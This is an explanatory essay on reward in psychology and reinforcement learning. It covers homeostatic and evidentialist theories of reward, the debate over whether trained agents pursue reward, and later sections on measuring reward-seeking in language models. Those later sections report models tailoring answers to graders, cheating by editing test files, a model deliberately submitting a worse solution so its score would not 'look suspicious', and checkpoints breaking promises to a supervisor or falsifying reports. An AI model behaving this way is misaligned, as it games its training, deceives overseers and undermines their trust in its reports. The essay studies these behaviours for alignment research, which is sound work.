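In most studies of human learning, the experimenter decides what counts as reward. A typical model assigns a reward of 1 to each point a person wins and updates the value of the chosen option by a fraction α of the error. It then multiplies the values by a number β and applies the noisy-choice rule, with a lower β giving noisier choices. Researchers fit α and β to each person's behaviour.

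Suppose someone tries one of two options and wins a point. With α at 0.5, the option's value rises from 0 to 0.5, and with β at 4 the model predicts an 88% chance of choosing it again. If the point is instead worth 2 to this person, the option's value rises to 1, and a β of 2 gives the same 88%. A researcher who assumes that every point is worth 1 will therefore mistake caring more about points for making less noisy choices.

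Eckstein and colleagues argue that fitted models describe behaviour but don't identify the mental process behind it, because infinitely many other algorithms would fit equally well. They tested 291 people aged 8 to 30 on three similar learning tasks. A person's learning rate α in one task didn't predict their rate in another, and how it changed with age also differed between tasks. Estimates of noise were more consistent across tasks.

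Their other example shows how a wrong model can mislead. When 187 people learned the right responses to three items, the fitted learning rate didn't change with age, but with five items it rose with age. The conflict disappeared when the researchers added working memory to the model, because people mainly relied on memory with three items. Eckstein and colleagues direct this criticism at parameters such as α, but it applies at least as strongly to the reward, which these models usually assume rather than estimate.

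Asking people how they feel offers a partial check. According to *Hidden Reward*, the feelings people expect and experience help explain behaviour that observable rewards, such as food and money, do not fully explain. Points and payments are therefore probably only part of what rewards people.

### Reward as relief from a need

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) explain why juice looks so much like a reward in the laboratory. In their view, an animal has desired levels of water, food and so on, and reward is movement towards them. If a monkey is thirsty but has no other need, each drop of juice reduces its shortfall by the volume of the drop, so the reward equals the volume. This stops being true as the monkey's thirst goes away, but the researcher has usually ended the experiment by then.

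Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give this idea a formula. They call the distance between the body's current state and its ideal state, or set point, the drive:

drive = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ᵐ)^(1/n)

Here hᵢ is the current level of something the body regulates, hᵢ* is its set point, and m and n control how the shortfalls combine. Reward is the drive before an event minus the drive after it. With m and n both 2, an animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water has a drive of 5. Drinking one unit of water lowers the drive to 4.24, so the reward is 0.76. If the animal lacked only water, the reward for the same drink would be 1, and if it needed nothing, the reward would be −1.

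The approach is practical because a physiologist can measure hydration or body temperature in ordinary physical units. But a researcher still has to choose m and n, and Hamidi and Deacon point out that the theory relies on an evolutionary explanation of where the set points come from. Evolved reward functions, like those in the simulations by Singh and colleagues, could provide that explanation.

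Under this theory, behaviour alone also can't show whether an animal is rewarded for becoming less thirsty or penalised for as long as it stays thirsty. Yoshida and colleagues show that, with discounting, maximising the reward for reducing drive is equivalent to minimising the discounted sum of future drives. Without discounting, the rewards on any route back to the set point add up to the initial drive, so a slow recovery is as good as a fast one.

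Animals may also have to learn how their needs change the value of things. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then fed some of them until they were full. When the lever no longer produced food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. When it did produce food, the full rats stopped after a few trials. They apparently had to eat while full to learn that food was worth little to them in that state. The homeostatic theory is consistent with this result if the body computes the reward but the rat has to learn what reward to expect.

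### Innate signals or acquired goals?

People pursue many things that don't relieve any obvious bodily need. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) traces the difficulty of explaining this to the two jobs that reinforcement learning gives to reward. Reward provides the signal that updates value estimates, and it is also what the agent ultimately tries to obtain. A simple, innate signal seems right for the first job but too crude for the second.

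Nativism, as de Font-Reaulx calls it, assigns both roles to innate signals, such as those that food, sex and injury produce. On this view, a banknote has value only because it leads people to expect such signals. Critics object that this reduces love and science to mere means to bodily rewards. Nativism also implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces the signal, which most people would regard as a disorder.

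A nativist can reply that there are more innate signals than food, sex and injury. Rigoli cites evidence that young children seek bonding and cooperation in every culture researchers have studied, and that they often pursue novelty without any other benefit. Such signals could help explain love and science, but anyone can invent an innate signal for any behaviour, which risks bringing back the old circularity. Meehl's test can help, because a real novelty signal should strengthen many kinds of action. The reply doesn't solve the problem of the button, since a device could produce signals of novelty or affection as well as sweetness. A nativist could say that innate signals shape what people value without being what they aim for, but that gives up the claim that the same thing both shapes people's values and is their aim.

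Rigoli argues that learning can add new rewards to the innate ones. The main evidence is a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, who showed rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water. They then put the rats off the sugar water by pairing it with a chemical that made them ill. In the final test, pressing a lever produced the cue but no sugar water, and the rats pressed it anyway. Rigoli concludes that they wanted the cue for its own sake.

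Temporal-difference learning could also explain this result. The cue acquired a high value during training, and the illness didn't lower that value because the cue was absent at the time. When pressing the lever produced the cue again, the error was 0 + V(cue) − V(lever), which is positive even though r is zero. An outdated value estimate could therefore have strengthened the pressing without any new reward.

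Rigoli thinks excluding such stored values from the reward function is too strict. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. With a learning fraction of 0.1, a stored value of 1 should fall to about 0.12 after the cue is presented alone 20 times, whereas a cue that had become rewarding in itself should keep its value. According to Rigoli, such cues do gradually stop motivating animals when no innate reward follows. This favours the stored-value explanation, although in related experiments the response to a cue returned when animals encountered it in a new setting.

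Juechems and Summerfield give learned goals a larger role. They suggest that people learn set points for things like financial stability and moral worth, and that progress towards any set point is rewarding. This would explain why people work hard to finish a puzzle or climb a mountain for no other apparent reward, and sometimes continue even when they know it will leave them worse off.

De Font-Reaulx objects that this leads to a regress, because acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning, and on this theory learning already requires a goal. The natural reply is that the regress stops at innate needs. Rigoli describes how people could acquire further goals from there, by associating new things with innate rewards or by adopting goals they see others pursue. Someone who wins approval for attending religious services and wearing traditional clothes might come to value tradition itself,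 though Rigoli calls this step speculative. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the goal-based account also needs innate signals. It then disagrees with nativism only about whether acquired goals ever become independent of those signals.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own proposal, evidentialism, separates the two roles. Innate signals update value estimates, but only as evidence about basic value, the hidden quantity that the mind tries to obtain. Similarly, people use activity in the retina to judge how far away a tree is, but they see the tree, not the retina.

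Suppose an agent thinks that sweet food is equally likely to have a basic value of +1 or −1. A bite produces a pleasant signal 80% of the time if the value is +1 and 20% of the time if it is −1. After one pleasant bite, the probability of +1 rises to 80% and the expected value rises from 0 to 0.6. If an electrode produces the signal instead, it does so regardless of the food's basic value, so an agent that knows about the electrode learns nothing and its estimate stays at 0. An ordinary temporal-difference learner would raise its estimate in both cases. Some proposed artificial agents are uncertain about their reward in a similar way.

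An evidentialist agent doesn't have to do these calculations. De Font-Reaulx points out that, under standard assumptions, ordinary temporal-difference learning will still find the right values if the signals match basic value on average. It will fail if the signals are systematically misleading, for instance if basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

Under evidentialism, reasoning can also change what people want. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. The example doesn't favour evidentialism over the alternatives, because a nativist can say that the person now predicts worse consequences. The electrode would be a better test, since nativists and evidentialists disagree about what a well-informed person should want.

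Addiction, the closest real case, seems to count against evidentialism. Many people know where a drug's effects come from and still want it, and in advanced addiction they may want it intensely while getting little pleasure from it. De Font-Reaulx claims only that a rational agent would disregard a signal it knows to be artificial, and compares such a signal to an optical illusion. Illusions can persist in people who know about them, so the desire for a drug could too. But this defense also makes the theory harder to refute, because any failure to disregard a signal could count as irrational.

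A deeper objection is that it isn't clear what basic value is, so it isn't clear what the evidence would be about. De Font-Reaulx answers that basic value is a quantity defined by its role in the mind, which is to regulate motivation in proportion to its size. Someone might try to maximise holiness, and psychologists could explain that person's behaviour even if nothing in the world is holy.

This explains how Kurt can pursue holiness but not how Kurt could learn about it. If nothing is holy, no experience can make Kurt's estimates of holiness more accurate. The argument that learning leads to the right values assumes there are right values, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world provides them. Researchers can record a burst of dopamine or measure how dehydrated a monkey is, but they have no comparable way to check an estimate of basic value.

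## Does training an agent with a reward make it pursue that reward?

In a computer, an engineer can trace a reward from the grader to every parameter it changes, whereas neuroscientists have to infer what a drop of juice changes in a monkey's brain. The formula for the parameter changes is short, and much of the argument over whether trained agents pursue reward is about what the formula implies.

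### One step of training

The rule that adjusted the preferences for the diamond and rock plans is a simple case of REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. As *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) sets it out, the general rule changes the policy by

Δθ = α(R − b)∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, Δθ is the change to them, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. R is the reward that followed, α is the step size as before, and b is a baseline, such as the average used earlier. The last term, ∇log π(a|s), is the direction to move the parameters to make the chosen action more likely. In tasks with many steps, the return replaces R.

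Suppose an agent in a video game comes to a fork, with a coin worth 10 on the right and nothing on the left. Its policy has two parameters, a preference x for going right and a preference y for going left. It turns these into probabilities in the same way as before (a "softmax" policy), so

log π(right) = x − log(eˣ + eʸ)

The slope of this expression is 1 − π(right) as x changes and −π(left) as y changes. If both preferences start at 0, the slopes are 0.5 and −0.5. Let α be 0.1 and b be 5. An agent that goes right and gets the coin adds 0.1 × (10 − 5) × 0.5, or 0.25, to x and subtracts 0.25 from y. It will now go right 62% of the time. Other rewards and baselines give these results, each from the same starting point:

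| The agent goes | Reward | Baseline | Change to x | New chance of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 5 | +0.25 | 62% |
| Left | 0 | 5 | +0.25 | 62% |
| Right | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Right | 10 | 15 | −0.25 | 38% |

Getting nothing on the left has the same effect as getting 10 on the right, because both rewards are 5 away from the baseline. A reward of 10 has no effect when the baseline is also 10. This happens once an agent gets the coin every time, because its average reward has then risen to 10, and although the agent keeps collecting coins, the coins no longer change it.

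An engineer can subtract a baseline without changing what the agent learns, because the baseline's effects cancel on average. If the agent goes right 60% of the time, the slope for x is 0.4 when it goes right and −0.6 when it doesn't, and 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 is zero. The same holds for any policy, because its probabilities add up to 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns against thinking of a baseline as a penalty or an extra reward. As long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action, it only makes the updates less noisy.

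Engineers training language models often sample several answers to one prompt and use the group's average reward as the baseline. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this method. If one of four answers to a maths problem is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The right answer gets a multiplier of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all four are right, every multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

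The policy doesn't receive R in these calculations. It computes its probabilities from the state and its parameters, and the training program uses the reward afterwards. An engineer could include past rewards in the state, but the rule doesn't require it.

### Shaped by reward

Vladimir Mikulik's essay *Utility ≠ Reward* uses this point to distinguish being optimised from optimising. People have optimised bottle caps for sealing bottles, but bottle caps don't pursue anything. Evolution optimised humans for replication, but if people pursued replication itself, many more of them would donate sperm and eggs. So we can't conclude from a policy's having been optimised for reward that it pursues reward, or that it pursues anything at all. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which Mikulik's essay draws on, calls the training algorithm the "base optimizer"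 and calls a trained network that itself searches for plans a "mesa-optimizer", whose objective may differ from the base optimizer's.

Mikulik also makes the stronger claim that a policy can't pursue its reward because it has no direct access to it. This doesn't follow, since people work for a reputation after their death, which they will never observe. A policy that could work out what its grader rewards could likewise choose actions that would score well, even if it never saw the reward itself.

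In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner says that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent, and suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" instead. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it will understand that if it pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again. Turner sees no reason for the robot to want that. A robot that cares about tidying would even have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would make it tidy less later.

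The refusal depends on the robot having learned to care about tidying. A robot that had learned to get the button pressed would have put just as much rubbish in the bin during training. Turner replies that training favours both goals equally, along with any others that coincide with the reward. If the exit from a maze is the only red object in it, training an agent to reach the exit also trains it to reach red things. An argument that agents will learn to pursue reward in particular needs a further premise.

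*Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a 2022 essay by Sam Ringer, makes the same case with an analogy to dogs. People usually compare reward to a biscuit that a dog learns to earn by sitting. Ringer thinks it is more like telling a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do, and killing the rest. The breeder ends up with dogs that sit on command, though none of them ever got a biscuit. The analogy shows clearly where reward acts, but the formula adjusts a single network instead of choosing among many. Ringer also considers it obvious that no trained model will have the goal of getting more reward, since the model never sees any. This claim has the same gap as Mikulik's stronger claim.

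Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the most reward, but Turner points out that they typically assume the learner tries everything. If these theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world for cocaine that was rewarding enough. A real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The formula also directly strengthens only actions the agent has taken.

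Turner has extended this argument to agents that can foresee their own training. Suppose an agent has learned to seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1 each, and a maze contains a blueberry that gives 100. If the agent predicts that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it may stay out of the maze, so the update never happens. Critics find this strange, because an agent that can predict the update should also be able to predict the reward of 100 and go and get it. But the agent would enter the maze for that reward only if it scored its plans by predicted reward rather than by expected raspberries.

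### A coin in a platform game

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what an agent learns when two goals earn the same reward. They used CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and everything else earned 0. They trained their network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall.

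The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent gets little reward in a new environment because it competently pursues something else. Unlike in specification gaming, where the agent scores well, the agent here scored badly on a reward function that was exactly what the researchers wanted.

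Counting coins without a baseline would have made the trained agent seem to be pursuing them. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because coins are often in the way. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The training method also used a "critic", a part of the network that estimates value and so helps to set the baseline. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So the policy was following neither the reward function nor the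 critic's estimates, and "move right" described it better than "get the coin" or "reach the wall".

Other games gave similar results. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent trained in mazes where keys were scarce, and earned rewards only for opening chests. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, though half were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return.

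This is the same problem as with the prize and split rewards, but here the ambiguity affects the learning algorithm instead of an observer. Every training level fits "get the coin" and "go right" equally well. Ringer concludes that the result is unsurprising, since training selected for both. Which one the network learns depends on other factors, such as which is easier to learn.

More varied training largely removed the ambiguity. Generalisation improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The experiments therefore show that a correct reward is not enough to produce an agent that pursues it. They are much weaker evidence about large models with varied training, because these agents were small networks trained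 from scratch that had no way of detecting that they were in training.

### Agents that choose by reward

Some agents pursue reward because their designers made it part of the rule for choosing actions. The clearest case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Suppose only two programs fit, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If going right earns 10 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and going left earns 0 in the first and 10 in the second, then the expected reward is 8 for going right and 2 for going left, so AIXI goes right.

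Turner agrees that AIXI is a reward maximiser, and adds that it would kill its makers to protect its reward unless the reward were constant. The disagreement is over whether real systems come to resemble AIXI. A program that searches through possible futures and scores them by an explicit reward resembles it on a small scale. At the fork, such a program would turn left as soon as its model showed the coin there, while the softmax policy would need new training to do so.

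Writers on AI disagree about whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, pursues reward. It searches through possible moves, but usually uses a network's estimate of who will win to score the positions it reaches. Turner argues that a search over learned estimates isn't a search over reward. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replies that the network only saves time, because a deep enough search reaches the end of the game and corrects the network's errors.

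Suppose the network rates a position after a queen capture at +0.8 and a quiet alternative at +0.3. With a shallow search, the program takes the queen, but if it searches deeper, it finds that the capture lets the opponent checkmate, which scores −1, and it makes the quiet move instead. So how closely the program's choices follow the real reward depends on how deep it searches. Gwern also notes that programs of this kind will give up pieces or territory to make a win safer, since their reward doesn't depend on the margin of victory.

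Turner limited the 2022 essay to "model-free" methods such as REINFORCE, which train a policy without a model of the environment to plan with. Gwern objects that a model-free method can still produce a policy that does its own learning and planning. If the left of two levers usually gives a reward and the right one usually doesn't, a simple network with no memory learns to pull the left one. If someone swaps the levers after training, the network keeps pulling the left one forever.

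Now suppose the levers swap repeatedly during training, and the network has a memory and receives a record of its past rewards. REINFORCE will favour a network that detects the swaps. If the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time, the bad one gives a reward 20% of the time, and the chance of a recent swap is 1%, each failure on the current lever is four times as likely after a swap. Four failures in a row therefore raise the odds of a swap from 1:99 to 256:99. A well-trained network will then change levers, even though its parameters are no longer being updated.

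This is a convincing counterexample to the claim that model-free training can't produce an agent that chooses by reward. But the network must receive its rewards as input or be able to infer them, and the source of reward must change often enough during training that tracking it earns more reward. The result also doesn't show that the network would choose reward over the task, as Turner's definition of a reward optimiser requires, because pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task.

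### Learning what predicts the score

A broader argument supplies the premise that Turner found missing. Many things correlate with reward in one environment, but few do in all of them. Red doors and right-hand walls stop predicting reward when the setting changes, whereas the grader's verdict always predicts it. Training in enough different environments should therefore favour a policy that works out what the grader will accept.

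Mistakes in grading strengthen the argument that training can produce reward-seeking. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 coding tasks, 50 of which have faulty tests that reject correct code. A model that always writes correct code passes 950. A model that works out what each test accepts can pass all 1,000, and its answers on the 50 faulty tasks score above the baseline, so the update strengthens whatever produced them. Critics of Turner think this makes reward-seeking a natural hypothesis, because grading by humans and test suites will always contain some mistakes.

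*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, generalises this. A pattern of computation inside a model gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen that pattern. Reward-seeking fits this description well, but so do other motives. A model with an unrelated long-term goal could collect reward just to get through training with that goal intact. A model with a collection of narrow habits, such as "write correct code" and "copy the expected output when a test looks wrong", could also pass all 1,000 tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several related goals plausible.

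A patchwork of habits has a disadvantage on unfamiliar tasks, where no habit fits yet but a model that thinks about the grader may still find a good answer. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this with a simplified mathematical model that divides a language model's attempts into those that reason about the grader and those that don't. Each approach has a success rate that improves with practice, and practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. In a single environment, reasoning about the grader can become dominant if it starts out more successful or improves much faster. As the number of environments grows, it can start out much rarer and still become dominant.

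These results depend on assumptions. In the main cases, reasoning about the grader is assumed to have an advantage on average and to carry over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does. If ordinary skill carries over better, variety could have the opposite effect. The essay doesn't test the results with training runs, but it proposes experiments to measure these quantities. Starting points matter in any case. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the strategies a model happens to try early can determine what it learns.

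### Which reward would it pursue?

"Maximises reward" can mean several things, as a reader complains in a review of Turner's essay. Suppose a coding model's answer passes its tests. The grader computes a 1, which one program writes to a log and another uses to update the model's parameters. During training, a model would try to pass the tests whether it was pursuing passing them, the 1, the log entry or the update.

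Suppose the model can access the log after each update. A model that pursues the stored number will change it to 1,000. A model that pursues the computed number will leave the log alone but might alter the grader. A model that pursues passing tests has no reason to do either, though it might well weaken the tests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that training favours pursuing a high number in the log only while the model can't edit the log separately. Once it can, its edits don't affect the update, so training stops rewarding that goal.

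In a comment on *Physics of RL*, Steven Byrnes draws a related distinction using a health app whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. An agent that treats the grader as part of the world might set its own reward to infinity. An agent that treats the grader as fixed might force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them, which would raise the reward without changing the program that computes it. Both agents plan ahead and maximise reward in some sense, but only the first pursues the number itself. The essay's author replied that the model wasn't meant to separate these cases. Under the model, any habit of thinking about the grading process and optimising for it is reward-seeking, so even if the model's predictions are right, they don't show which of Byrnes's agents training would produce.

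### Language models that already know about reward

In December 2025, Turner withdrew part of the 2022 argument, conceding that a language model has read about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner had argued that an agent would learn to care about things like rubbish and bins long before it had any idea of reward, so its goals would already be in place by the time it understood reward. That is plausible for a robot that starts with no knowledge.

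The concession matters because, under the formula, a reward can't strengthen thinking about the grader if the model never does it. But if the model thinks about its grader in one attempt in a hundred, and those attempts score above the baseline, each of them makes such thinking a little more common. Prior knowledge also weakens the comparison with evolution that both Turner and Mikulik use. Our ancestors could hardly have pursued the spread of their genes, because they didn't know that genes existed.

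Turner gives two more reasons why reward optimisers now seem more likely than they did in 2022. Models are trained on many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward, and may come to behave the same way. Giving language models the priorities their developers choose has also proved easier than Turner expected, so a developer could probably make a reward optimiser on purpose. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one by itself, and maintains that specification gaming is different from valuing the reward signal.

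### What the disagreement is about

Some of the dispute comes from the definition of reinforcement learning. "It trains agents to maximise reward" may describe the training algorithm's purpose or the trained policy's behaviour. Turner says he challenged Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, over a talk on this subject. One reader of the story suggested that Bengio only meant that training searches for a policy with high reward, which Turner doesn't deny. Turner answered that Bengio had clearly been talking about what trained policies do in new situations. The coin experiment shows that the claim, read this way, isn't true by definition.

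Turner's claim that reward functions don't represent goals is also partly about words. It holds for the trained policy, which may not come to share the designer's ordering of outcomes. The designer can still use a reward function to express that ordering, as Abel and Ho describe.

Other disagreements depend on the algorithm. The code for AIXI or a simple search program shows that the agent chooses actions based on predicted reward. For REINFORCE, the code shows only how reward changes the parameters. Reading it isn't enough to tell what the finished policy does, because the same code can produce a policy that tracks reward or one that always goes right.

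The claim that the usual training of large language models will produce reward optimisers is a forecast that evidence can support or weaken. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model increasingly sided with its grader during training. Turner has published conditions under which the 2025 prediction would fail. But behaviour alone is weak evidence of motive. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that a model that games its tests may be seeking reward, trying to look successful, following a mix of habits, or serving some other goal.

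The forecast also depends on how often graders make mistakes. If they never did, a model would gain less by thinking about them, since doing the task well would already earn the highest score. Thinking about the graders is likely to raise a model's score more on tasks that are harder to grade.

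## Can reward-seeking be measured in present-day AI models?

Suppose a trained coding model always writes code that passes its tests. It may be trying to do what its developers want or what its grader rewards. If the developers want code that passes the tests, both aims lead to the same code, so nobody can tell from the code which aim the model has.

The two aims come apart only when the developers and the grader disagree. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with an explicit loop or with a "comprehension", which does the same work in one line. This is what each kind of model would write:

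| Grader rewards | Developers prefer | Model that follows developers | Model that follows grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensions | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | Comprehensions |
| Loops | Loops | Loops | Loops |
| Comprehensions | Loops | Loops | Comprehensions |
| Loops | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | Loops |

The two models behave differently only in the last two rows, and adding such cases to the training doesn't help. Researchers got the agent in the coin game to seek coins by moving the coin in a few levels. But here the reward always comes from the grader, so if developers add tasks where the grader's scores differ from their own judgment, training strengthens the model that follows the grader. If they correct the grader first, that difference disappears and the two models behave alike again.

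### What models write about their graders

Developers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and this reasoning often mentions graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that guessed, unprompted, what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it. Another Anthropic model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which includes written reasoning about how a grader will score or reward the model.

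Models' remarks about reward are hard to interpret. Turner points out that when a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it may be using "reward" as loose shorthand for doing well, or copying the way AIs talk in its training data. It may also want the reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Written reasoning may also fail to show that a model is aware of a grader. Anthropic's monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about a grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that when researchers suppressed the internal representation of graders, the model earned less reward on tasks where cheating was easy. But the suppression mostly changed habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and most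 of the awareness looked like a passive expectation of being graded.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related behaviour, published a way to measure reward-seeking that doesn't rely on what a model writes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) treats reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers change those beliefs and see whether the behaviour changes too. Inverse reinforcement learning leaves so many explanations open partly because someone who only watches an agent can't change its beliefs.

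The method has five steps.

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which, say, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership insists on loops.
2. A language model turns each of the two preferences into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model they are testing on these documents, which means training it further to predict their text. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
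4. Both copies do the same coding tasks. The prompts mention neither preference.
5. The researchers compare how often each copy writes comprehensions.

The grader gap is then

gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions and the leadership wants loops − rate when the grader wants loops and the leadership wants comprehensions

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows the leadership has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0.

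The documents describe only what each party prefers. They never show an AI acting on a preference, because the model might simply imitate that behavior. They also have to cover two parties, since an earlier version with only one failed. In that version, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law and wrote comprehensions, which made it look loyal to the EU in the measurement.

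Comprehensions and loops suit the test because neither is better, so a model has little reason to choose one except to please somebody. The researchers also used the choice between single and double quotation marks and the choice between two ways of handling errors. They tested conflicts between the grader and the users of AI models, and between the grader and the fictional EU law.

### A model in training

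The researchers mainly studied a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They took four checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of the run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints is the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations.

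As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other three authorities. Gaps among those three, such as between users and leadership, changed much less, so training probably didn't just make the model more responsive to whomever the documents described. Averaged over all 14 evaluations, the estimated probability that the gap had grown was 1.000 for each of the three pairings with the grader. But in one evaluation that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users had probably shrunk, and in a set of ordinary multi-step coding exercises the evidence for growth was weak.

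Nobody is harmed by the wrong quotation marks, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In this evaluation, a model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a coding task. To get the necessary access, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish. One copy learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while the leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. These are the rates at which they broke the promise:

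| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing didn't make it more dishonest. When it learned instead that the grader rewards honesty, it mostly kept its word, even though the leadership in that version wanted the task finished.

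In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an unfinished task. It made the promise and broke it. A second evaluation, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, also found a small gap early in training and a large one late.

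A difference in percentage points can mislead when a rate is close to 0 or 100%, because the rate has little room to move. For the style choices, the researchers therefore compared the logarithms of the odds. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 67% counts about the same as a rise from 98% to 99%, because each roughly doubles the odds. The honesty gap converts to about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one, so the gap grows on both scales.

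### Does the gap measure what it should?

To check the method on models whose preferred authority was already known, the researchers fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. For example, the model trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over the user.

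The other three evaluations were harder, and on all of them the model that was supposed to please users slightly favoured the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* attributes this to the model, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the new preference for pleasing users was not very firmly established. That is plausible, and this model had moved towards the user compared with the original. But the researchers knew which answer to expect. Someone testing an unfamiliar model wouldn't, and might take a gap near zero as proof that the model favours neither side. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for determining whether a single model favours the grader or the user.

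A more independent check came from Redwood Research, which had used reinforcement learning to train two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where they could cheat. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader across its three opponents rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's staff already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the cheating more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5.

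The documents in this test never mentioned editing test files. A model that had learned only to edit test files would not be expected to change how it wrote lists, so the training seems to have produced a broader tendency to please graders. The starting figure of 33 points came from the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which is a released model, so a lean towards the grader isn't confined to unreleased checkpoints without safety training.

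Each of these figures comes from a single round of fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with an earlier recipe and a smaller model, the final rates differed by no more than 4 points, much less than the 78-point gap. But the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so completely new documents might produce more variation.

### Rival explanations

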